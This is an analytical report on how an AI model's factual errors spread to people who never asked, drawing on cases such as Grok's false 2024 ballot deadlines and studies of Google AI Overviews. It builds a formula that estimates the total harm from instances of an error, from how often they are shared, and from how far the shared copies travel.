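# Estimating the harm of an AI model's error when it spreads beyond the person who asked

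## How one wrong answer reaches people who never asked for it

Many of an AI model's wrong answers reach people other than the person who asked. People post screenshots of chatbot answers, some products publish their answers directly on social media, and writers paste AI text into documents that others then trust. Errors are usually judged only by their effect on the person who asked, and an estimate of harm that leaves out these later readers can be far too low. An estimate can also be too high if it assumes that a large audience always means a large harm. One of the better documented early cases of an error spreading this way is a list of false election deadlines from the summer of 2024.

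### The ballot deadlines of July 2024

President Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, posts on several social media platforms were repeating a claim from Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas. If that had been true, the Democrats could not have put Vice President Kamala Harris on the ballot in those states. In fact, none of the nine deadlines had passed. Jindal and Sherman (2024) checked each one for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Post says there are 9 states where Biden’s name can’t be removed*. The earliest was Washington's, on 20 August, and the latest was Indiana's, on 10 September.

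On 5 August five secretaries of state, the chief election officials of their states, wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk. Their letter (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024) is the main record of how the answer spread. Only subscribers to X's paid tiers, Premium and Premium+, could use Grok at the time, and it carried a disclaimer asking them to verify its information. But the false list was "captured and shared repeatedly" in posts that, according to the letter, reached millions of people. Grok kept giving the answer until 31 July, ten days after Biden withdrew.

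The letter gives no method for its figure of "millions", so that figure should be treated with some caution. Its other large number, 37 million, is the number of constituents the five offices serve, not the number of people who saw the list. Neither figure is needed to show that the answer spread beyond the paywalled product that produced it. On the day Biden withdrew, it was circulating on Instagram, which X does not own.

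X was slow to correct the answer. PolitiFact published its check on 23 July, eight days before X fixed the error. In the Washington Post's *Secretaries of state urge Musk to fix AI chatbot* (2024), Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, described the company's first response as "the equivalent of a shoulder shrug". On 21 August, X told Simon's office about a broader change, in which Grok would direct people who used election-related terms to vote.gov, a government website, according to the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Secretaries of State Welcome Changes to X's AI Search Assistant* (2024). The secretaries had asked for CanIVote.org instead, but *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) quotes them as welcoming the change.

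Grok and its competitors have changed a great deal since then, so the episode doesn't show how often today's models make this mistake. But shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

The false list is one *error type*, a particular wrong answer to a particular kind of question, however many times the model gives it. Each time Grok gave the list counts as an *instance*. The subscriber who asked is the *direct user*, and everyone who saw the list without asking for it belongs to the *secondary audience*. An *exposure* is one person seeing the error once, which is close to what platforms count as an impression or a view. *Reach* is the number of different people who see it. Someone who scrolls past the same screenshot three times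 adds three exposures but only one person to the reach. The secretaries' "millions of people" seems to refer to reach. If someone got that figure by adding up view counts, it was a count of exposures, and the reach was smaller.

### Four routes

The simplest route is a user sharing a private answer. Payne (2024), in *Biden CAN Be Replaced On Ballots As 2024 DNC Nominee*, documented an example for the fact-checking site Lead Stories. On 21 July an Instagram user posted Grok's list with a caption claiming that Biden's name could not come off the ballot in those states and that no one could be added. Grok's answer, as quoted in the post, covered only the deadlines. The user added the stronger claim, which PolitiFact later rated false. Payne's transcription of the post also lacks the disclaimer that subscribers saw. People who see a shared answer may therefore get a worse version of the error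 than the original user did, with a more confident claim and no warning.

Some products post their answers publicly, so the user doesn't decide whether to share them. X users can call on Grok in a public thread, though *Asking Grok* (2026), an analysis of 169,137 such exchanges, found that its replies reach limited audiences. False answers in public threads are a particular worry during breaking news. After the US activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, chatbots including Grok and Perplexity gave out false information, and an innocent person was misidentified as the shooter, according to *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry is weak evidence about how errors spread through public threads, because it consists of machine-written summaries and does not separate public replies from private answers.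 It still illustrates that the person an error hurts may be neither the user nor anyone in the audience.

An error can also reach many people without anybody passing it on, because the model gives the same wrong answer to each person who asks. Grok did this in several wordings, including one quoted by the Washington Post in which the ballots were already "locked and loaded". A model that gets a date wrong can mislead everyone who asks until somebody fixes it, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake misleads only the people who ring that clerk. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message, since a model's decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". The passage is about users with good and bad intentions, but the reasoning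 also applies to factual mistakes. The people misled this way did ask the model, so they enter the estimate as direct users, through the number of instances. Each of them may then start a new chain of sharing.

The last route is copying, where the answer is copied into a page or document that people or models later rely on. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, in England, gave Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of public events, a written report on an upcoming football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report mentioned a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, recounts in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the chief constable denied, first to inspectors and then to a parliamentary committee, that AI was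 used to prepare the report. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot.

The importance of this error is easy to overstate. The group had advised barring the away fans on 16 October, eight days before it received the report. Cooke found that the police briefing that day did not contain the report's further inaccuracies, though he thought they would have been in the commanders' minds. He listed eight inaccuracies from the report and linked only the invented match to AI. The IOPC (2026), the police conduct watchdog, describes the report as having "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. Its investigation was still open in August 2026 and includes an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

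The case does show how thoroughly copying can hide where an error came from. Members of the group had no reason to suspect that a line in a police report came from a chatbot. The group was tiny compared with a social media audience, but its advice helped decide who could attend the match, and the chair had planned to use the report to reconsider the question from scratch.

Models also draw on copied text. When Grok gave its list of states, it cited a post on X by a conservative commentator, according to *X’s Grok chatbot is misleading voters about the presidential election* (Gallagher, 2024). Gallagher does not report where the commentator got the list, so Grok may have been repeating its own earlier mistake or a person's. In both cases, a single public post was helping to produce new instances of the error.

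### Likelihood, severity and who needs an estimate

Risk assessment combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The EU's AI Act defines risk this way, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, so a one in a hundred chance of losing £50 is an expected harm of 50 pence.

People use "severity" both for how badly one person suffers and for the overall grade an organisation gives a problem. It is safer to call the first *gravity* and the second a *severity rating*. The rating combines gravity with other factors, such as how many people are affected and whether anyone can undo the harm. Anthropic likewise lists the severity of a harm and its breadth as separate considerations. An assessor who lets audience size affect the gravity score, and then multiplies that score by audience size, counts the audience twice.

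Risk assessors need an estimate before release to decide whether an error type needs a safeguard, such as a link to an official voting site. An estimate also helps in *red-teaming*, which is testing a model for harmful or wrong outputs before or after release. Testers never have time to look for every error type, so they have to choose. Incident responders start work after the error is out and can only affect what happens next. On 23 July 2024, someone at X would have needed to estimate how much more harm Grok would do if it kept giving the answer, and how much the existing screenshots would do even if it stopped.

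### The estimate

All of these people can start from the same formula:

H = n × (d + s × A × c × e)

*H* is the total expected harm from one error type over some period. Each instance of the error does an expected harm *d* to the direct user. With probability *s*, someone shares the instance or the product posts it, which leads on average to *A* further exposures. Correction prevents some of those and leaves a fraction *c*, each of which does an expected harm *e*. For *n* instances, the total is *H* = *n* × (*d* + *s* × *A* × *c* × *e*). Both *d* and *e* already include the chance that the reader believes the error and acts on it, and they must be in the same unit.

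Suppose a chatbot gives too late a date for renewing a parking permit, and that renewing late costs £30. The numbers below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Instances | 2,000 |
| d | Expected harm to a direct user | £1.50 (one in 20 renews late) |
| s | Probability that an instance is shared or posted | 0.01 |
| A | Mean further exposures per shared instance | 400 |
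| c | Fraction of those exposures that correction does not prevent | 0.75 |
| e | Expected harm per further exposure | £0.15 (one in 200 renews late) |

Each wrong answer leads to 0.01 × 400 = 4 further exposures on average, 3 of which remain uncorrected. At 15 pence each, these add 45 pence to the £1.50 that the direct user loses. For 2,000 wrong answers, the total harm is 2,000 × £1.95, or £3,900. The secondary audience accounts for 6,000 exposures, three times the number of direct users if each asked once, but only £900 of the harm, because most people who come across the wrong date have no permit to renew.

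If the product instead posts every answer publicly (s = 1), but a typical answer gets only 20 further exposures, 15 of those exposures survive correction. The secondary harm per instance rises to £2.25 and the total becomes £7,500, which is more than when one answer in a hundred reached a large audience.

Whatever the value of n, the secondary audience matters more than the direct users when s × A × c, the uncorrected further exposures per instance, is greater than d divided by e. In the parking example that threshold is 10. For the 2024 ballot deadlines it was probably much lower. Those deadlines applied to political parties, so nobody lost a vote simply by believing the list. The more likely harm was doubt about whether Harris could lawfully be a candidate, and a subscriber who asked Grok had little more at stake than a stranger who saw the screenshot. With d and e about equal, the wider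 audience matters more once each instance leads to more than one uncorrected exposure. The public record doesn't provide the other values in the formula. The secretaries' "millions" is at best an estimate of n × s × A as a whole.

Correcting an answer at its source and correcting copies already shared also affect different terms in the formula. When X fixed the answer on 31 July, it stopped n from growing, but the fix didn't affect the screenshots already on Instagram. Only a fact-check, a label or a removal there could have lowered c.

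A is the factor most likely to give a false sense of precision. A *cascade* is a post and all the reposts that descend from it, and a few enormous cascades can account for most of the exposures. Statisticians call a quantity *heavy-tailed* when rare, very large values make up much of its total. An average of 400 may describe 99 posts that almost nobody saw and one that 40,000 people saw. Multiplying averages can mislead further if the instances that spread most are also unusually harmful or harmless.

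Each factor therefore needs separate treatment and its own evidence. A company can count n at least roughly from its logs, but s and A depend on the behaviour of people who may never have used the product. The product's design comes before s and A because it determines who can see an answer.

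## Where the answer appears and how often it is repeated

An answer in a private chat reaches one person, while a news alert can send a single sentence to half a million phones whose owners hadn't asked a question. An assessor who knows the product can therefore roughly estimate n, the number of instances, and the first audience, meaning everyone who sees the answer where it originally appears.

For most products, n comes from multiplying three numbers:

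n = Q × a × w

*Q* is how many times people ask the question in the period, *a* is the fraction of those questions that get an AI answer, and *w* is the fraction of those answers that contain the error. Suppose people search for a local tax deadline 200,000 times in a month. If 65% of the searches bring up an AI summary and 30% of the summaries give the same wrong date, the number of wrong answers shown, *n*, is 200,000 × 0.65 × 0.30, or 39,000. The company that runs the product can usually get *Q* and *a* from its logs. To estimate *w*, someone has to ask the question many times, in the words people really use, and count the wrong answers.

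### Six kinds of product

The table compares six common settings. In the last one, a company's software sends requests to another company's model through an API (application programming interface) and gets text back.

| Where the answer appears | Who sees it by default | How people pass it on | Who can withdraw it | Who can count its viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | The person who asked | Screenshot, copied text or link | The provider can fix future answers, but not screenshots | The provider can count askers, but not people who see a screenshot |
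| Public reply bot | The asker and anyone reading the thread | Repost or quote, in one tap | The platform can delete the reply, but not screenshots | The platform can count impressions |
| Search summary | Each person who searches | Screenshot or copied text | The search company can change the summary or switch it off | The search company can count searches that displayed it |
| News alert | Everyone who receives it | Screenshot or word of mouth | Hardly anyone, once phones have displayed it | The sender can count deliveries, but not readers |
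| Organisation's own assistant | A customer or member of staff | Copying into emails, reports and decisions | The organisation can fix the assistant, but not the copies | The organisation can count conversations |
| Text published through an API | Readers of the page or document | Links, reposts and search results | Only the publisher | The publisher can count page views, but the model's developer can't |

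People who type a question into a search engine count as direct users, even if they wanted links and not a generated answer. Everyone who receives a news alert belongs to the secondary audience, so in the formula for total harm, d is zero, s is 1 and A starts at the number of recipients. If a publisher sends one wrong alert to 500,000 phones, n is 1 and A is 500,000. If the publisher's headline is correct but each of the 500,000 phones generates its own summary and a fifth of the summaries are wrong, n is 100,000 and A is 1. Errors in the summaries are harder to notice because the publisher never sees the summaries.

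Published text raises a similar problem, because the developer logs one request whether ten people read the resulting page or ten million do. The direct user is whoever requested the text, which may be a program, and the readers are the secondary audience. With an organisation's own assistant, the developer may also have agreed not to read its customers' traffic. If a council ran the parking-permit chatbot from the earlier example, the council could look up how many people had asked about renewal dates, while the developer might not know that anyone had.

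### Public replies on X

Public replies are the easiest of the six to study from outside, because X gives an impression count for each one. The 169,137 exchanges in *Asking Grok* come from the feature's first twelve weeks, 7 March to 28 May 2025. To get around X's cap on search results, the researchers ran a separate search for each minute of that period. They then fetched the user's prompt and the post it responded to. They left out exchanges in which the prompt or the reply had disappeared, so the sample understates Grok's worst mistakes if those were the most likely to disappear.

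The median Grok reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the prompts were replies inside existing threads, where casual readers are less likely to see them, and the researchers think this explains the small audience. They conclude that the person who asked is the main reader. That conclusion doesn't fit the count very well, since the asker would have to view the reply dozens of times to account for most of the 44 impressions. Even without a repost, a typical Grok reply could pass the threshold of ten uncorrected exposures in the parking-permit example.

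The formula requires a mean, however, and 44 is a median. *Asking Grok* plots the full distribution of impressions but reports no mean. If every reply in the sample had 44 impressions, the total would be 7.4 million. A single reply with 7.4 million impressions would double the mean to 88 without changing the median. X could calculate the true mean from its own counts, and it would help to list the few replies with the most impressions separately.

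Grok's median response time was 2.68 minutes after the prompt. By January and February 2026 it had fallen to 59 seconds, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which used a 10% sample of posts asking Grok whether something was true. Corrections by people take far longer. X's main system for them is Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and X displays a note once raters with differing rating histories find it helpful. Of the 69,157 posts in *Asking Grok* that users had asked Grok about, only 4.9% received a note, and raters judged fewer than one in five of those notes helpful. The median time from the original post was 7.53 hours to the first request for a note, 10 hours to the first written note and 21 hours to the first helpful one. In 85.7% of cases where a helpful note appeared, a user had already called on Grok.

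Those times are for the post that somebody asked about, not for Grok's reply, and volunteers seem to correct replies rarely. In Wack and Warren's sample, 5,384 of the posts that users questioned were themselves replies, and only one of them had a displayed note. It is therefore safer to assume that Community Notes will prevent almost no exposures to a wrong public reply.

The early dates limit what we can conclude from *Asking Grok*. More than three-quarters of users called on Grok only once, which looks more like curiosity than habit, and the study covers one assistant on one platform. The researchers also didn't check whether the replies were right. Their figures therefore help estimate the audience per reply but not n.

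The best source for the number of requests is *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026). The February 2026 version counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision that put the number at 1,555,275. By either count, the two bots together received an average of more than 6,000 such requests a day.

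The agreement rates also changed between versions of the paper. In February, Renault and colleagues reported that, in a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity did so 57.7% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the revision, which covered 188 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap between Grok's rate and the fact-checkers' own rate therefore fell from 9.5 percentage points to 1.4.

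It would be a mistake to read 54.5% agreement as 45.5% error and announce 760,000 wrong fact-checks. The professionals disagreed with each other in over a third of cases, and on many posts there may be no single right verdict. A different figure in the February version gives a firmer minimum. On posts that both bots had rated, one bot said true and the other said false 13.6% of the time. They can't both have been right, so at least 6.8% of the two bots' ratings of those posts were wrong. The real rate is probably a good deal higher, since this method misses every case in which both bots made the same mistake. On posts that Community Notes had found misleading, the bots rated 21% to 28% as true, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*

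To find w for a particular error type, which none of these averages gives, an assessor has to take one claim, count how often users asked about it and record what the bot replied. The news site Indicator runs a public tracker that does part of this. It lists the posts that drew the most requests for a Grok fact-check, along with the median reply, as Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most* explains. The individual replies matter too, because Grok doesn't always give the same verdict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found some verifications that contradicted each other and some that were wrong.

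Measuring the spread of the chatbots' errors after Charlie Kirk's killing would have required separate counts of public replies and private answers. Anyone could have searched X for replies containing a wrong name and added up their impressions before X or the bots' owners deleted any. Only the companies could have counted the private answers. In breaking news, w also changes by the hour. Before the police release a name, an answer that names anybody is likely to be wrong, but two days later the same question may get a correct answer. An average for the week would hide how high w is in the first few hours, when the most people are asking.

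The few people who first see an answer may also include someone with a much larger audience. During the "No Kings" protests against the Trump administration, several US politicians based posts on Grok's incorrect replies about television footage, according to *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI*, from the small debunking site That's Nonsense. The article gives no view counts.

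### Search summaries and the 51 million errors an hour

With search summaries, how often an error is repeated matters more than the audience for any one answer. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had more than two billion monthly users by July 2025. That figure covers the whole product, whereas a given error reaches only the people who search for that subject, though it can reach nearly all of them.

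In April 2026, The New York Times' *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* estimated that the overviews gave tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The newspaper had asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test them on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions for testing language models. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

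Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. The calculation assumes that every search shows an overview and that the searches resemble the test questions, but both assumptions are false.

Oumi's test can't show how often overviews appear, because its program retried any search that came back without one. Other measurements vary widely. Pew Research Center found a summary on 18% of the searches it studied in March 2025. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending US queries in March and April 2026, but half of those queries were about sport. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (July 2026) gave estimates from two analytics firms, 43% from Similarweb and 48% from Semrush. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*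 (2026) found the highest of these rates, with overviews on 484 of its 499 English queries.

The table applies each share to 571 million searches an hour. The 3% column is an invented lower error rate, for comparison.

| Searches behind the figure | Share with an overview | Errors an hour at 9% | Errors an hour at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trending US queries, spring 2026 | 13.7% | 7.0 million | 2.3 million |
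| Pew's sample, March 2025 | 18% | 9.2 million | 3.1 million |
| Similarweb's estimate, July 2026 | 43% | 22.1 million | 7.4 million |
| Semrush's estimate, July 2026 | 48% | 24.7 million | 8.2 million |
| 499 English queries in an audit | 97.0% | 49.8 million | 16.6 million |
| Every search | 100% | 51.4 million | 17.1 million |

The two analytics firms' estimates are the most recent attempts to cover searches in general, and they cut the headline figure by about half. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, explicitly assumed that half of all searches show an overview and arrived at 225 billion errors a year, or 616 million a day.

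The error rate is harder to adjust. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) gives the fullest report of Google's main objection, that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for. The objection is reasonable. OpenAI's question writers kept only questions that one of its older models had answered incorrectly, so the set is harder than a random sample of factual questions, and many searches aren't factual questions at all. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had no part in the test, called the objection "somewhat valid" but added that outside evaluations are still needed.

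Google also complained that SimpleQA is full of errors and that Oumi used one AI model to grade another. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on a corrected version built by Google differ by no more than about three points. That difference is small relative to 91% accuracy, but it is a third of the 9% error rate. If a third of the apparent errors were faults in the answer key, every figure in the table's 9% column would fall by a third. Oumi checked a small sample of the grading by hand. It says it used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and a newer version of its own model, HallOumi, to judge whether the cited pages supported them, although press accounts name HallOumi as the grader.

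The 9% figure also excludes some errors, because Oumi scored only the fact that the question asked for. An overview can get that fact right and add something false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions a summary that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. Xu and colleagues split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages that the overview cited. The pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, conflicted with one another on 1.4% and didn't address another 7.0%. An overview contained 13 claims on average, so there was about one contradicted claim for every three overviews. Oumi found much weaker support, with only 67% of claims backed by the cited sources. This may be partly because Oumi used only the passages that each overview linked to, while Xu and colleagues used the full pages. An unsupported claim may still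 be true, so neither study's figures are error rates.

Even a perfect total would not give an assessor the value of n, which counts only one type of error. A 9% error rate could mean that Google always gets the same 9% of questions wrong, or that it gets every question wrong 9% of the time. If a million people ask the same question, the first possibility gives either a million wrong answers or none, and the second gives 90,000. Scoring one answer per question can't distinguish the two. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that overviews can differ for identical searches made seconds apart, so the truth is probably somewhere between the two. To estimate n, it is therefore more useful to run one important question fifty times than to test fifty different questions.

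The wording of those test searches also matters because it changes a. In Xu and colleagues' data, 64.7% of queries phrased as questions brought up an overview, against 9.5% of the rest. The share was 72.6% for queries beginning with "when" but only 7.5% for queries in the politics category. A search for "when is the ballot deadline" belongs to both groups, so its rate can't be determined from any published average. News events can also change the share quickly. It rose to 32.1% on 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II Moon launch.

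### The same mistake from several models

A company that correctly counts how often its own model makes an error may still underestimate the total, because other companies' models make the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of them with ten options, 349 models were compared, and two models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

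More recent tests also found that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models gave the right answer to nearly every question, yet a majority vote among them scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts, where there are no preset wrong options to choose from. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

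Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models make the same mistake on ordinary questions. Every model is given the same tempting wrong option, while a chatbot answering freely can be wrong in many more ways. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the overlap, because two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

The 60% is also easy to misuse, because it applies only when both chatbots are wrong. Suppose two chatbots each receive a question 10,000 times and the first always gets it wrong. If the second fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures, the expected number of extra instances of the error is 10,000 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3,000. Averages like this are useful before release, when nobody knows which errors will occur. Once an error type is known, the assessor can put the question to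 the other chatbots.

Shared errors also make it less useful to check one chatbot's answer against another's. If both give the same wrong date, the user is likely to come away more confident in it. Researchers face the same problem. Wack and Warren checked a sample of Grok's verdicts against a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts where it could reach a conclusion. This is good evidence that Grok wasn't answering at random, but weaker evidence that it was right, since both models could make the same mistake.

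### When an error becomes a source

Errors also multiply when somebody copies one into a page that a model later reads. The New York Times test shows how this can happen in search. According to The Decoder, Google's summary of Bob Marley's museum gave the opening year as 1987 instead of 1986, and cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Nobody seems to have traced the source of the wrong year. It may well have been a person's mistake, but a model's mistake on those pages would have had the same effect.

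If each instance leads to an average of r new instances through copied text, the total is n + nr + nr² + …, which equals n ÷ (1 − r) when r is below 1. With r at 0.2, 1,000 instances become 1,250. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until somebody corrects the copies or the model stops using them. People who read the copied page are counted in A, as exposures, because n includes only new answers from a model.

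No one has measured r for ordinary factual errors. The nearest evidence comes from fabricated academic references, which are unusually easy to trace because their titles can be checked against real works. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large counts. Topaz and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The share of papers with fabricated references rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues, who covered four collections of papers, estimated that about 146,932 fabricated references appeared in 2025 alone.

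Checks before publication stop only some non-existent citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8% of them get past the moderators of a preprint platform, where researchers post papers before journals review them. Some of these citations then get their own entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, so the next author who looks one up will find what appears to be confirmation that the cited work exists.

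Most of these references differ, so the totals combine thousands of error types, each with a small n. A few have spread widely. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), Ben Williamson, one of the paper's supposed authors, follows the papers that cite an article he never wrote. *GhostCite* (2026) found the same invalid citation in 16 papers at leading AI conferences. It also traced how later papers copied a prominent paper's mistake in the details of a reference.

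AI did not cause all of this. As Tay notes, references to non-existent papers circulated before language models did, and authors have always copied citations without opening the papers. A repeated false reference may therefore be one model's error that people copied, an error that a model made on many separate occasions, or a human mistake that models picked up. The number of papers containing the reference is the same in all three cases, but fixing the model would stop new instances only in the second.

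Counts of fabricated references may also miss the ones cited most often. Topaz and colleagues treated a reference as fabricated only if its title was absent from four databases, including Google Scholar, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. An invented paper cited often enough to have a Google Scholar entry would therefore not be counted.

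## Whether an error is shared and how many people then see it

The wider audience for an error depends on *s*, the probability that someone shares an instance of it or the product posts it, and *A*, the mean number of further exposures per shared instance. When a product posts every answer publicly, *s* is 1 and only *A* needs estimating. For a private chat, both are uncertain, and researchers have studied *A* far more than *s*.

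### How often people share an AI answer

Nobody seems to have published the proportion of private chatbot answers that users pass on. A company could count how often people press its share button or copy an answer. But many people who copy an answer only want it for their own notes, and a screenshot may leave no record in the company's logs.

The nearest figures come from Grok's public replies on X. At least half of the replies in *Asking Grok* had no reposts. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GrokSet*, collected 182,707 conversation threads involving Grok from March to early October 2025, and Grok's replies in those threads averaged 3.74 reposts. Both results can be right if a few replies get very many reposts. The samples also differ, since Migliarini and colleagues left out threads with fewer than two turns and warn that their method may favour busy or controversial conversations.

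Neither figure can be used for *s* in a private chat. Reposting a public reply takes one tap, and the people who do it are already reading the thread. A private user has to take a screenshot or copy the text, then choose where to post or send it. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) lists common reasons for sharing screenshots of other people's posts, including moving a post to another platform, keeping evidence in case the author deletes it, making a joke and adding a comment. Most of these apply to chatbot answers too. A chatbot may answer differently the next time, so a screenshot is often the only proof of the original wording. People also share screenshots in private messages, where outsiders can't count them.

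An assessor can still find a lower limit for *s*. Suppose a chatbot gave a wrong answer 40,000 times, according to its logs, and a search of public platforms finds 12 people who each posted their own copy. Then *s* is at least 12 ÷ 40,000, or 0.0003. The real value is higher because the search misses private messages and deleted posts.

A survey can put an upper limit on how often users share answers. If 3,000 randomly chosen users report what they did with their last answer and none of them shared it, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in a thousand. (This is the rule of three, which gives roughly 95% confidence.) Even a rate that low may matter. If a shared answer gets 1,000 further exposures on average, sharing one answer in a thousand adds an average of one exposure per answer.

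People share some kinds of content far more than others, so a survey about ordinary answers may also give the wrong sharing rate for a particular error.

### What makes people pass a post on

Novelty and emotion both seem to matter to whether an error is shared. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, traced about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, using verdicts from six fact-checking organisations to separate true rumours from false ones. They measured novelty by comparing the rumours' topics with those of tweets that about 5,000 of the people spreading them could have seen in the previous 60 days. The false rumours were more novel, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim that novelty caused the sharing. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media*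 analysed the wording of the rumours themselves and found more negative language in the false ones, and more words that convey disgust, fear and surprise.

People also share posts to show which group they belong to. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that this works against Grok, which has no social identity and usually writes in a neutral tone. Within the same conversation, its replies got an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's did. But reposts are a better guide to how far a post travels, and Grok's replies averaged 3.74 reposts against 4.00 for people's, a difference within the margin of error. Users quoted Grok's replies slightly more often than people's, an average of 0.68 times against 0.55. A quote shows the answer to the quoting user's followers, with a comment that can add the emotion or group loyalty the answer lacked. The Instagram user who posted Grok's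 ballot deadlines in 2024 did much the same by adding a stronger claim in the caption.

Psychologists who study misinformation have also argued that people often share a post without considering whether it is true. If so, a claim's falsity does little to keep *s* low.

The ballot deadlines had most of the features that encourage sharing. They were new, alarming and useful to one side in an election. A wrong renewal date for a parking permit has none of these features, so *s* may well be hundreds of times lower. A single sharing rate for all of a model's errors therefore makes little sense.

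### Most posts go nowhere

The most detailed measurements of cascade size come from a period when researchers could work out who had passed a post to whom. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, reconstructed about a billion cascades from tweets that linked to popular news, video, picture and petition sites between July 2011 and June 2012. They traced each repost to the account that had most likely shown it to the reposter. About a quarter of the posts named no source, and for those they chose the account that had posted the item most recently among those the user followed. They estimate that about 95% of all their attributions are correct.

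The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, or three reposts for every ten original posts. About 99% of all posts were either originals or reposts by direct followers of the original poster. One cascade in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000. The paper's introduction gives rounder figures, about one in a thousand for moderately popular posts and closer to one in a million for viral hits. Goel and colleagues later define a popular cascade as one that reaches 100 posts and again put the rate at roughly one in a thousand, but that is four times the rate they counted, so the counted rate is safer to use.

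People often picture a hit as something that passes from friend to friend, like a cold. But a celebrity with ten million followers can produce the same total in one step. To measure where a cascade falls between these extremes, Goel and colleagues defined *structural virality* as the average distance between all pairs of people in it, where distance is the number of reposting steps that separate them. For a cascade of *n* people, with *d(i, j)* as the distance between person *i* and person *j*, the definition is:

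ν = Σ d(i, j) ÷ (n × (n − 1))

The sum counts each pair of people twice, once in each direction. Suppose a post gets 100 reposts. If 100 people repost it directly from the original poster, nearly every pair of people is two steps apart, and structural virality is 1.98. If each person instead reposts it from the one before, in a single chain, structural virality is 34.

Most large cascades were much closer to a broadcast from one celebrity's account than to a chain of reposts from person to person. Even among pictures and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions, which few large accounts promoted, had medians between 7 and 8. For news, the median rose from about 3 in cascades of 100 posts to a little under 8 in cascades of 3,000.

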